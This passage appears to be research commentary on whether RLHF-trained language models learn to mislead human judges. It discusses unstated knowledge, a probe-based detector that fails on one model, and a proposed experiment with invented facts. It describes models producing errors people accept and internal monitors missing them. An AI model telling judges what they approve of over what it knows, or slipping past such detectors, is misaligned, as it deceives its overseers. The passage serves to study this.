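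Experiments support parts of the argument. *Inside-Out* found signs that models hold some answers they never state, which supports the first condition. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* shows that training on imitated approval can produce errors that people accept, but not that the model knew they were errors. Wen and colleagues also trained a detector on the model's internal activity. The original version of this detector caught a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code almost perfectly, but on Wen and colleagues' model, the detector did little better than chance at finding incorrect programs. Either the model had no internal sign that a program was wrong, or the detector missed it, and only the second explanation would fit the argument.

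A direct test needs facts that the model can state correctly and the judge gets wrong. The invented facts that Davidson and colleagues taught their models could be used. A researcher could teach a model the updated version of each fact, leave the judge with the old one, and train the model on the judge's verdicts for half the facts. The model would retain the old versions, as the models in that study did, so it could give either answer. If it began to give the old version for the other half too, it would have learned to answer as the judge would.
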